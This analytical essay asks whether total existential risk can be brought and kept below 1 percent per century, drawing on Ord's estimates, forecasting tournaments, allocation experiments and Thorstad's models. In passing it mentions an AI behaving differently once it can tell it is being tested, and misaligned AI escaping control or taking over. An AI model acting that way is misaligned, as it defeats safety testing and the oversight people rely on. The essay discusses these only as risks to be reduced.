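Other allocations are possible, but allowing more risk from one source means cutting another further. If AI were allotted 0.5 percent, its risk would have to fall by a factor of 20 instead of 29. If the extra 0.15 percent came from the share for engineered pandemics, their risk would have to fall by a factor of 67 instead of 17. Keeping the risks from nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage at their current levels would use up almost a third of the budget.

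These cuts come on top of the response that Ord's figures already assume. Their size also depends on how accurate his figures are. The risk from AI has to fall by a factor of about 10 if every estimate is three times too high, and by a factor of 86 if every estimate is three times too low.

The allowance for unforeseen risks is unusual because nobody can design a vaccine or a treaty against an unidentified danger. Lowering Ord's figure for these risks requires either measures that help against almost any danger or good evidence that the unknown dangers are smaller than he thinks.

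### A budget from the tournament's figures

The 2022 forecasting tournament gives much easier targets. Its forecasts run only to 2100, so the table converts them to a full century by assuming a constant rate. The row for everything else is the forecasters' direct estimate for all causes minus the sum of the rows above it. Part of that difference may come from adding medians rather than from real danger.

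| Extinction risk per century | Superforecasters | Experts | Allowance for the experts' figures | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.49% | 3.8% | 0.4% | 10 times |
| Pathogens | 0.02% | 1.3% | 0.2% | 6 times |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.09% | 0.7% | 0.15% | 5 times |
| Natural causes, except disease | 0.005% | 0.005% | 0.005% | None |
| Everything else | 0.7% | 1.8% | 0.2% | 9 times |
| **Total** | **1.3%** | **7.6%** | **0.955%** | **8 times** |

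On the experts' figures, people would still have to make large cuts in several risks at once to bring the total below 1 percent per century. On the superforecasters' total, halving the risks from AI and nuclear weapons would be just enough. If the causes the superforecasters named are a complete list, the total is already about 0.6 percent and no cuts are needed.

Both columns cover only extinction. Someone who puts the chance of a permanent dictatorship or an AI takeover with survivors at 1 percent would have to add that to either total. For the superforecasters, this would raise the cut needed to get below 1 percent from about a fifth to more than half.

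### Funding in proportion to risk

In *The Precipice*, Ord recommends funding work on each risk in proportion to its share of the total risk if the risks are equally tractable, meaning that the same increase in effort would solve the same proportion of each. He recommends the same division when nobody knows which risk is more tractable.

Under that rule and Ord's figures, about $53 of every $100 would go to AI, about $18 each to engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks, $11 to other human-made risks, and about 50 cents to nuclear war. Under the superforecasters' figures for named causes, AI would get even more, about $81, while nuclear weapons would get $16 and pathogens less than $3. AI comes first in both cases, even though the two estimates of total risk differ enormously.

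Hadshar reports that when the tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide resources, both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers' time. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second only when asked, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody yet spent anything on these risks. Hadshar suggests they thought AI was underfunded at present but needed less in total. They may also have been thinking of disasters short of extinction, which they considered nuclear weapons more likely to cause.

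*A critique of The Precipice*, an essay by four writers on one chapter of the book, objects that Ord never justifies the rule. He credits it to the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, and the earliest version the four could find is only a conjecture. They are right about that. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt guesses that people who know how valuable each problem is, but not how hard, should work on all of them at once, dividing their effort in proportion to each problem's value.

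The same essay by Cotton-Barratt contains the material for a better argument. Suppose a field has ten problems that take a month each, ten that take ten months and ten that take a hundred. Solving the first ten takes 10 months of work, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each tenfold increase in effort therefore brings roughly the same benefit, so progress grows with the logarithm of effort. If spending x on a risk of size r removes an amount proportional to r × log(x), then one more dollar removes an amount proportional to

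r / x

Money does the most good when an extra dollar removes the same amount of risk wherever it is spent. If returns are logarithmic and the risks are equally tractable, this happens when r / x is the same for every risk. Spending is then proportional to r, which is Ord's rule.

The critics also object that the risks are not equally tractable. They think scientists understand biological risks fairly well and mainly need engineering and regulation to deal with them, while nobody has a precise account of how AI would go wrong. On Ord's figures, the risk from AI is three times as large as the risk from pandemics, so if pandemics are three times as tractable, the two should get equal funding.

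*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that it is a very strong claim to say one problem is a hundred times more tractable than another. It would usually require the first problem to be unusually easy, or the second to have no feasible plan of attack. The critics fear something close to the second condition for AI. Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war, so a hundredfold gap in tractability would be just enough to cancel the difference in size.

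### What large cuts do to the rule

Logarithmic returns can't continue all the way to a twentyfold cut, because the formula would eventually predict removing more risk than there is. Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and removing 95 percent of a risk is near the end.

*A critique of The Precipice* describes another assumption, which Ord mentions in an endnote: changing the *odds* of something by a given factor should take about the same resources whatever the starting odds. If a given sum halves a small risk, then spending about the same sum again should halve what remains, and so on.

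The best plan is then to spend on the largest risk until it is no larger than the next. On Ord's figures, AI would get all the money until its risk had fallen from 10 to 3.3 percent. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks would then get money too, as would other human-made risks once the first three had each fallen to 2 percent. The plan would bring the total down to 0.95 percent by cutting each of these four risks to about 0.16 percent and spending nothing on the smaller ones. AI would need six halvings and the other three between 3.7 and 4.4 each, so AI would get about a third of the money instead of more than half.

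That plan takes 18.5 halvings in total. The allocation in the first table takes 23, mainly because it also cuts the risks from nuclear war, climate change and environmental damage. But some risks probably cost more to halve than others, and those should get larger allowances. If halving the risk from AI costs 1.75 times as much as halving the risk from engineered pandemics, AI's allowance should be 1.75 times as large, as it is in the table.

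Timing also matters, because less work will have gone into a problem if it arrives early. Since returns diminish, an extra year of work on an early problem does more good. A technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) concludes that people should give early scenarios more priority than their probability and severity alone would suggest.

Ord's rule gives the ideal division of spending for the world as a whole, not for each donor, and he advises individuals and groups to move the world's spending towards it. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, he thinks small groups will usually do best by concentrating on a single risk. The notes also suggest that when nobody knows which risks are tractable, a good part of the money should go towards finding out.

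### Measures that lower several risks at once

*A critique of The Precipice* argues for spending first on resilience, the ability to withstand disasters and recover from them, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an unprecedented event. A small population would need food, water, medicine and shelter to survive, and then energy, building materials and preserved knowledge to recover. The essay's examples include island refuges, where some people might escape a disaster, and work on feeding people after harvests fail. It gives lower priority to space colonies because they would take too long to become self-sufficient and already attract a lot of money.

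The four writers admit that their approach is brutal, since it accepts the deaths of many people as long as enough survive. They would therefore build resilience to an acceptable level and then work on preventing particular disasters.

Refuges and food supplies can provide only part of the reduction needed. If they halved the existential risk from pandemics, nuclear war, climate change, environmental damage and natural hazards, Ord's sum would fall from 19 to 17.2 percent, because most of it comes from other risks. A refuge would be little use against an AI that pursued the survivors or a permanent world government. The same halving would remove about 1 percentage point from the experts' total of 7.6 percent.

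Peace between great powers would lower more of the listed risks than the refuges would, including the risk from AI. If guaranteed peace cut the 17.2 percent left after the refuges by a tenth, in line with Ord's estimate, the sum would be 15.4 percent. Together the two measures would remove about a fifth of the risk, and the rest would still have to fall about sixteenfold.

Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, propose improving how groups make decisions. They compare this to giving a tightrope walker a balancing pole, which helps against both gusts of wind and stumbles. In the experiments they review, groups that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at others, and a single factor explained 43 percent of the variation in performance. How members interacted mattered more than their individual skill. Better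 forecasting methods, such as prediction markets, are one way to apply this to global risks. But getting rival governments to cooperate is very different from running a good team in a laboratory, and Yang and Sandberg acknowledge that research offers no set method yet.

Broad measures are almost the only option for unforeseen risks. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird suggests that research on global priorities and better decision-making in institutions are among the best ways to deal with them. Ord generally prefers measures aimed at a particular risk because he thinks broad ones, such as education and peace, already get more attention.

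A twentyfold cut looks less daunting when people can work on several stages of the same disaster. Yang and Sandberg distinguish prevention, response and resilience. For an engineered pandemic, these correspond to the chance that an outbreak starts, the chance that it spreads worldwide and the chance that humanity never recovers. The risk is the product of the three, so cutting each to a little over a third of its present level would be enough:

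2.7 × 2.7 × 2.7 ≈ 20

However, the stages have to improve against the same pathogens. If better vaccines and better refuges both work only against diseases that spread slowly, the danger from fast-spreading diseases does not fall.

### How people divide a budget

People may not divide money well even when they have all the numbers. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation for reducing existential risk. They had $100 million to divide between three independent risks, and their goal was to maximise the chance that none of the disasters happened. For each risk, they saw the chance of disaster and how far it would fall if they spent the whole budget on it. Each person did six tasks from a set of 120.

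Humanity must avoid every disaster to survive, so the chances of avoiding each one multiply. A small increase in one of these chances can therefore help more than a much larger increase in another. Suppose the chance of surviving one disaster is 4 percent and the chance of surviving another is 40 percent. Raising the first by 5 points, to 9 percent, gives an overall chance of 3.6 percent, while raising the second by 40 points, to 80 percent, gives only 3.2 percent.

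The optimal solution depends on one ratio for each risk. If s is the present chance of surviving the risk and a is how much the full budget would add to it, the ratio is

c = s / a

A low ratio means that the danger is great, or easy to reduce, or both. If k risks are worth funding, the best share of the budget for each is

share = 1/k + (average c of the funded risks − c)

Suppose we have a 30 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 45 percent chance of surviving another, and spending the full budget on either would add 30 percentage points. Dividing each chance by that gain gives ratios of 1 and 1.5, which average 1.25. The first ratio is 0.25 below the average, so the first risk should get 0.5 + 0.25, or three-quarters of the money. That gives a 27.6 percent chance of surviving both risks, compared with 27 percent if the money is split evenly or all spent on the first.

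Participants spread the money too evenly. Entropy measures how even an allocation is, from 0 if one risk gets everything to about 1.1 if all three get the same. Participants' allocations averaged 1.03, compared with 0.83 for the best allocations. Participants tended to give more to risks that money could reduce easily. Their main mistake was giving too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive.

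Helping people with the arithmetic did not improve their allocations. One version of the task described the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. Another also told participants how many times larger that chance would become if they spent the full budget on preventing that disaster, which is the information needed to find the optimal solution. Of the participants given this information, 59 percent failed a check on whether they had understood the task, compared with about a third in the other versions. Elga and colleagues recommend offering decision-makers a choice between complete spending plans, each labelled with the total risk it would leave.

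This matters less when the risks are small. In an online exchange with Elga, Vasco Grilo pointed out that the disasters in one of the experiment's examples had chances of 98, 91 and 57 percent, which left humanity less than a 0.1 percent chance of survival. With much smaller risks, people can simply add up the reductions. Elga agreed, and calculated that if humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving one risk and a 99 percent chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the first is worth only 10 percent more than the same improvement in the second. Ord's figures for AI and nuclear war roughly match this example. Once every risk is below 1 percent, the difference is less than 1 percent.

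Grilo's point does not justify an even split. If all the risks are small and each extra dollar does as much good as the last, it is best to spend everything on whichever risk falls most per dollar. Only diminishing returns justify spreading the money, and the experiment did not include them. Its participants were also members of the public, not officials.

*People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, a preprint, did include diminishing returns. Participants played 100 rounds for money, with a 2.5, 5 or 10 percent chance of "extinction" in each. Anyone who went extinct lost their whole bonus and could earn nothing more. Before each round, participants could pay to reduce that round's risk, and every £0.02 spent halved it.

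Suppose a player has £5 at stake, counting both past and expected earnings, and each 2p payment halves the risk of losing it. Against a 10 percent risk, the first payment removes 5 percentage points, which is worth 25p. The fourth removes 0.625 of a point, worth about 3p, and a fifth would be worth less than it cost. The player should therefore pay four times, leaving a risk of 0.625 percent. Against a 2.5 percent risk, the player should pay only twice, which also leaves 0.625 percent. As in Ord's endnote, the best plan brings large and small risks down to the same level.

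The participants instead spent too much on small risks and too little on large ones, and did not adjust their spending properly as the game went on. As a result, they went extinct more often than players following the best strategy would have. An earlier experiment, *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, was more encouraging because people understood the difference between losing only their future earnings and losing their past ones as well.

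If governments make the same mistake, they will spend too little on the largest risks even after everyone agrees which those are. Starting from Ord's estimates, that would keep the total above 1 percent, because halving all the small risks lowers it by about 0.16 of a percentage point, while halving the risk from AI lowers it by 5 points.

### Checking that a risk has fallen

Suppose people make all these efforts and announce that the total risk has fallen from one in six to 0.95 percent per century. The period since 1945 is too short to distinguish between these rates. It would take about 1,700 years of survival to favour the lower rate by 20 to 1.

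Asteroids are an exception because astronomers could find nearly all the large ones and calculate their orbits, whereas nobody can catalogue future pathogens or AI systems.

Smaller accidents are a possible substitute. If a type of accident happens once a year on average, the chance of going three years without one is about 5 percent, so a gap that long suggests that the rate has fallen. For an accident that happens once a decade, the same evidence takes 30 years. The biology and security experts surveyed in 2025 put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent a year, so equally strong evidence of a fall would take about 1,000 years without one. The most useful accidents to count are therefore minor and frequent, such as infections in laboratories. But a fall in minor accidents shows that the risk of extinction has fallen only if the two have the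 same causes. Safer laboratories, for example, would not stop someone from releasing a pathogen on purpose.

People can also test their defences directly. A health agency can time how long it takes to detect a mock outbreak, and an AI company can run a system through thousands of situations in which it might cause harm. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 trials, the company needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. The result holds only for situations like those tested, and an AI that could tell it was being tested might behave differently afterwards.

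Another approach is to ask forecasters again and see whether their estimates have dropped. This has been an unreliable measure, because the median can change even when the risk has not. The tournament's 88 superforecasters gave a median of 0.38 percent for extinction from AI by 2100. Among the 78 who also answered a later survey, the median of their original forecasts was 0.225 percent, so leaving out ten people lowered it by about 40 percent. Asking for odds instead of percentages could also change the answers.

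If the organisers asked the same people the same question again, a twentyfold fall would stand out from this noise, but the cut of about a fifth that the superforecasters' total requires would not. Even a clear fall in the estimates would show only that opinions had changed. *A critique of The Precipice* says there is no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and hardly any way to check whether estimates like these are accurate.

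The best available evidence would probably be a series of smaller claims that people can check separately, such as how many laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA, how quickly a factory can switch to a new vaccine, and how long a refuge can feed its occupants. Each could support a claimed reduction in risk at one stage of a disaster. AI would require similar evidence that developers can detect and stop a misaligned system.

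Such evidence would have to be very strong, because the budget leaves little room for doubt. The allowances in the first table add up to 0.95 percent. The chance that the measures against AI have failed completely, leaving its risk at 10 percent, must be below about 0.5 percent, or the total goes back above 1 percent. If the measures were instead meant to cut the risk from AI a hundredfold, to 0.1 percent, people could accept a 3 percent chance that the measures had failed completely.

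## Keeping the total below 1 percent in later centuries

Bringing the total below 1 percent this century would not guarantee that it stays there in the next. A return to one in six for a single century would carry as much risk as 18 centuries at 1 percent. To stay under the limit, people would have to keep existing dangers small and deal with each new one as it appeared. How hard that is depends partly on how many of today's dangers will end by themselves.

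### Lasting risks and one-time transitions

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom separated state risks, which last as long as some condition does, from step risks, which come from a one-time change. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids to illustrate state risks. The chance of a collision by 2030 is higher than the chance by 2029 because people are exposed for longer. Nuclear arsenals are another state risk, and the clearest step risk is the arrival of the first very capable AI systems.

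Each year that people put off reducing a state risk adds to the danger, which is a reason to act soon. Delaying a transition does not in itself make it more dangerous, and may make it safer if people use the time to prepare.

If advanced AI arrives this century, and humanity survives it and faces no further danger from it, the sum of Ord's estimates falls from 19 percent for this century to 9 percent for the next. Nuclear war would still contribute 0.1 percent as long as the arsenals existed.

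But the transition may not happen this century. On Ord's figures, nobody builds AI more intelligent than humans this century in 50 of every 100 futures, people build it and keep control in 40, and they build it and lose control in 10. In 50 of the 90 futures where people don't lose control, the transition is still ahead. If such AI were certain to arrive in the next century and people again lost control one time in five, the risk from AI in that century would be 50/90 of 20 percent, or about 11 percent, slightly higher than this century's 10 percent.

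A low total for one century may therefore mean only that people have postponed a dangerous step. For example, a worldwide ban on advanced AI could greatly reduce this century's risk, but the next century would benefit only if the ban held or people had learned by then to build such systems safely.

Some human-made risks can last long after the transition that created them, so the EA Forum entry is too quick to infer that most existential risk comes from transitions. Its argument is that human-made risks are much larger than natural ones and tend to be step risks. But the danger from engineered pathogens lasts as long as people have the tools to make them, and it can grow as the tools spread. AI could also leave a lasting risk if somebody could still build a misaligned system long after others had built safe ones.

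### The time of perils and existential security

The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that on many planets, intelligent beings discover science and gain the power to destroy themselves. Some set limits in time and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others perish. The time of perils hypothesis applies this idea to humanity. It holds that existential risk is high now and may stay high for several centuries, but will fall to a very low level if people survive that long.

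Ord takes a similar view in *The Precipice*. He calls the goal existential security, a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low.

A constant existential risk of 1 percent per century makes a catastrophe practically certain over a long enough time. If the risk instead starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth of its value every century, the risks of all future centuries add up to only 10 percent, and humanity has about a 90 percent chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe. If it falls by only a hundredth of its value each century, that chance is about 37 percent.

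### What a safer century is worth

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the case for reducing existential risk depends heavily on the time of perils hypothesis. He first made the argument in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) and developed it in *High risk, low reward*. He starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

Let v be the value of one century of human life and r the risk per century. The model assumes that neither ever changes and that nothing of value follows a catastrophe. Call the value of the whole future V. With probability 1 − r, humanity gets through the coming century, gains v, and then faces the same future again, which is also worth V:

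V = (1 − r)(v + V)

Collecting the terms in V gives rV = (1 − r)v, and so

V = v(1 − r) / r

At one in six, the future is worth 5v, or five centuries like this one. At 1 percent it is worth 99v.

Now suppose people cut this century's risk by a fraction f but leave later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × r. Getting through is worth v + V, which comes to v / r. The benefit is therefore

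f × r × v / r = fv

Halving the risk for one century adds half a century's value whatever the risk r is, because r cancels out. If r is one in six, halving it raises the chance of survival by 8.3 percentage points, and survival is worth 6v. If r is 1 percent, halving it raises the chance by only half a point, but survival is worth 100v. Even removing all risk for one century adds no more than the value of one extra century.

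A permanent cut is another matter. Reducing the risk by the fraction f in every century is worth

f / (1 − f) × v / r

Reducing the risk from one in six to 1 percent is a 94 percent cut. If the cut lasts one century, it adds 0.94v to the value of the future, where v is the value of one century. If it lasts forever, it raises the value of the future from 5v to 99v, a gain of 94v, which is a hundred times as large.

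Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk today has astronomical value, far greater than that of relieving poverty, for instance. People who make this claim often say the risk is very high. In his model, a high risk doesn't raise the value of reducing risk for one century, and it lowers the value of reducing it permanently. He thinks the best way to defend the claim is to suppose that the danger will soon pass.

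To test this, he lets the risk stay at r for N centuries and then fall to a lower level. Cutting this century's risk by f then has two benefits. It makes the remaining dangerous centuries more likely to happen, which is never worth more than v. It also raises the chance of reaching the safe period by

f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1)

and that is worth a great deal if the safe period is likely to be long. The table gives his results for a cut of one tenth when the risk during the perils is 20 percent per century. The figures are multiples of v.

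| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The benefit is large only if the period of high risk is short and the later risk is far below 1 percent. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. The first faces it only for a weekend and has good reason to concentrate on surviving. The second faces it for a year, so they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

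The assumption that every century has the same value is easy to dispute. If a century's value grows in proportion to how far ahead it is, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.6v when the risk per century is one in six, and 10v when it is 1 percent. If value grows with the square of that distance, the figures are 6.6v and 1,990v. Growth therefore makes reducing risk more valuable, but mainly for people who think the risk is already low.

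### The demands of a very long future

In 2013 Bostrom considered a future in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. He argued that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, points out that this must mean cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time in the whole billion years. For even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting 10 million centuries, humanity would need

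(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 0.00000001

The solution is a risk of about 1.8 in a million per century (Thorstad gives 1.6), which is more than 5,000 times lower than 1 percent. If the risk stayed at 1 percent per century, humanity's chance of lasting a billion years would be less than 1 in 10^43,000.

No single generation can keep the risk that low by itself. Thorstad calculates that if the target is one in a million and the present generation runs a risk of one in ten, the next 100,000 generations would have to run no risk to make up for it. Each generation would make sacrifices mostly for people it would never meet, and could not punish a later generation that stopped making them.

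Reducing one risk also brings less benefit when other risks are high. Thorstad reworks a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk from pathogens by 1 percent in every century. The estimate assumes that a population of 10 billion could otherwise live on Earth for a million years. If pathogens carry a risk of 0.5 percent per century, the programme costs about $200 per year of life saved under his formula when the total risk is 20 percent per century, and about 50 cents when the total is 1 percent.

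Thorstad discusses a calculation by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, who compared two ways to spend $1 million: on health care, for a guaranteed gain of 10,000 healthy years of life, or on making extinction less likely over the next thousand years. Tarsney assumed that humanity would afterwards spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light. Spending on extinction risk did more good if the continuing risk was below about 1.3 percent per century. Thorstad then assumed that settlers would take a thousand years to develop each new planet before moving on. That lowered the threshold to about 0.15 percent, so whether it is close to 1 percent depends on how fast people settle space.

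### Better institutions and richer societies

Sagan blamed the present danger on humanity gaining power faster than wisdom. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may grow up, and hopes it will acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. He thinks humanity as a whole could become more patient even if the average person did not.

Thorstad objects that neither of them explains why wisdom should grow quickly or how far the risk would then fall. For example, joining a united world would make preventing extinction 20 times more important to a country that has 5 percent of the world's people and cares only about its own citizens, but he considers that orders of magnitude too small an increase. Some countries have appointed officials or citizens' assemblies to speak for future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

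The objection is stronger against astronomical value than against the 1 percent limit. If twenty times as much concern cut risk to a twentieth, unity alone would bring the total from one in six to below 1 percent, but there is no evidence that risk falls in proportion to concern.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offered a more precise mechanism in an economic model in 2020. In it, risk rises with the output of consumer goods, C, and falls with the output of safety measures, H:

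risk = δ × C^ε / H^β

The constant δ sets the starting level of risk, and ε and β set how strongly each kind of output affects it. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety. Risk may rise for centuries at first. But if consumption does not increase the risk much faster than safety measures reduce it, the risk eventually falls towards zero, quickly enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

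Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that it fits the largest risks, because engineered pathogens and misaligned AI come from advances in technology rather than from people buying more. Safety research can also be dangerous. A technique for pushing asteroids away from Earth could push one towards it, and Ord himself has warned against developing the technology. The model also assumes that society divides its resources as well as possible, which Thorstad doubts because each country would rather let others pay for preventing extinction.

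### Settling space

Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from disasters that strike only one planet. Suppose there were ten self-sufficient colonies, each with a one in six chance of destruction each century. If their fates were independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same century would be about 1 in 60 million. But if there were a 1 percent chance of a disaster that destroyed every colony, the total risk would be at least 1 percent however many colonies people built.

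Thorstad thinks the largest risks would reach every settlement. Settling space helps most against natural hazards, which total only 0.01 percent in Ord's table. He finds it hard to believe that an AI able to take over Earth would fail against a few people on Mars, or that someone able to infect everyone on Earth could not get the disease to another planet. Colonies many light years away would have more warning, but people will not settle that far out for many millennia.

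Rendall (2024) answers in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that a misaligned AI can travel as information only if somebody at the other end receives it. Some settlers would leave Earth to escape its dangers and might cut off all communication. A long future would require only a minority of such colonies to survive.

One reader replied that an AI determined to kill everyone would not need a receiver. It could send a probe, which is much easier than sending a colony, and a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thought that an AI or anyone else was unlikely to want to hunt down hermits so far away. Another reader pointed out that the colonies might depend on Earth for manufactured goods for a long time, in which case they could not outlast it.

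Settlement could also create new dangers. According to The Space Review, Daniel Deudney's book *Dark Skies* puts space settlement in the same category as nuclear war and argues that people should not attempt it for at least several centuries. In *Security Among The Stars*, Christopher Lankhof argues instead that settlement would make humanity much safer at a manageable cost if done properly. Rendall accepts that settlement might do more harm than good, and claims only that Thorstad was too quick to rule out a large benefit.

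### New dangers and protective AI

*The discount rate is not zero*, a 2022 forum essay, gives three reasons to expect that existential risk will never approach zero. Old threats persist, so people would have to guard safe AI systems against misuse indefinitely, much as they do nuclear weapons. Inventors keep creating new threats, a process Bostrom compares to drawing balls from an urn. Dangerous technologies also become cheaper and easier to use.

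The essay assumes that today's risk is at most ten times the long-run level, and estimates a long-run rate of 1 in 10,000 per year. That is almost exactly 1 percent per century, and it would give humanity an expected 8,200 more years. The tenfold limit is a guess, but the estimate describes a possible future in which people keep the risk near 1 percent per century without ever becoming safe.

How much new technologies raise the total depends on whether their dangers last. Suppose the transition to advanced AI is over and the remaining risks add up to 0.6 percent per century, as in the budget based on Ord's figures. If every century brings a new technology with a one-time risk of 0.1 percent, the total is 0.7 percent each century. If each new technology instead keeps adding 0.1 percent in every later century, the total reaches 1 percent in the fourth century and passes it in the fifth. To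 stay below 1 percent, people would eventually have to eliminate old risks as fast as they created new ones.

Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, replies that the risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He expects cheap detection and sterilisation to stop pathogens, and local production to let economies recover after disasters. Most importantly, he expects aligned AI to block misaligned AI and to enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He gives humanity a better than 50 percent chance of reaching a state in which the risk is about one in a million per century, not counting the chance that we live in a simulation and somebody turns it off.

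When a reader suggested that misaligned AI might still pose a risk of 1 to 5 percent per century, Shulman answered that the first such systems pose the greatest danger. An AI that escaped human control today could multiply rapidly, because nobody is using most of the energy and materials in the solar system. In a world already full of aligned systems, an escaped AI would be vastly outnumbered and have no unused resources for expansion.

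This is the most direct answer to the essay, because it explains how one transition could reduce many lasting risks at once. Thorstad does not rebut it. He mentions protective AI only in a footnote to *High risk, low reward*, where he says the subject raises too many questions to settle in one paper. Rendall considers that a serious gap.

Whether the total stays below 1 percent still depends on the protective systems staying aligned and on nobody capturing them. A system able to enforce a treaty for billions of years could also keep a dictatorship in power for that long. Building such a system could therefore reduce the risk in later centuries while increasing it in the century of the transition.

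### When lasting safety is only a possibility

Rendall's other essay, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, suggests a 5 or 10 percent chance that AI, space settlement or an unforeseen development will secure humanity's long-term survival. He says this is only his own judgement, though he is fairly confident that 0.5 percent would be too low.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* that even a small chance of reaching near-zero risk can matter a great deal. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10 percent chance that humanity, having escaped one catastrophe, would avoid the others long enough to achieve it. Preventing the catastrophe would then be about 100 times less valuable than if it guaranteed a safe future. That reduction makes little difference when estimates of the number of future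 people run as high as 10^52.

A reader of that essay replied that the argument had changed. People used to say only that technology was dangerous and that the future could contain vast numbers of people. The new version also assumes a technology powerful enough to remove every other risk, which, the reader said, will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is possible. Another reader expected larger promised payoffs to be less likely, as they commonly are in ordinary life.

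The total may not stay below 1 percent even if Bentham's Bulldog is right about the value of preventing extinction. A small chance of an enormous future can make up most of the expected value, but it does little to lower the risk in the next century. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that humanity reaches lasting safety by the end of this century, and that otherwise the risk remains at one in six. The risk for the following century is then 15 percent. If the chance of lasting safety were 50 percent, the risk without it would have to be below 2 percent per century for the total to be below 1 percent.

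Risk in the distant future can also look low because dangerous worlds seldom last that long. With the same 10 percent chance of lasting safety, anyone still alive after 30 centuries would have about a 96 percent chance of living in the safe world, and would face a risk of only about 0.6 percent in the next century. But humanity would have about a 10 percent chance of surviving until then.
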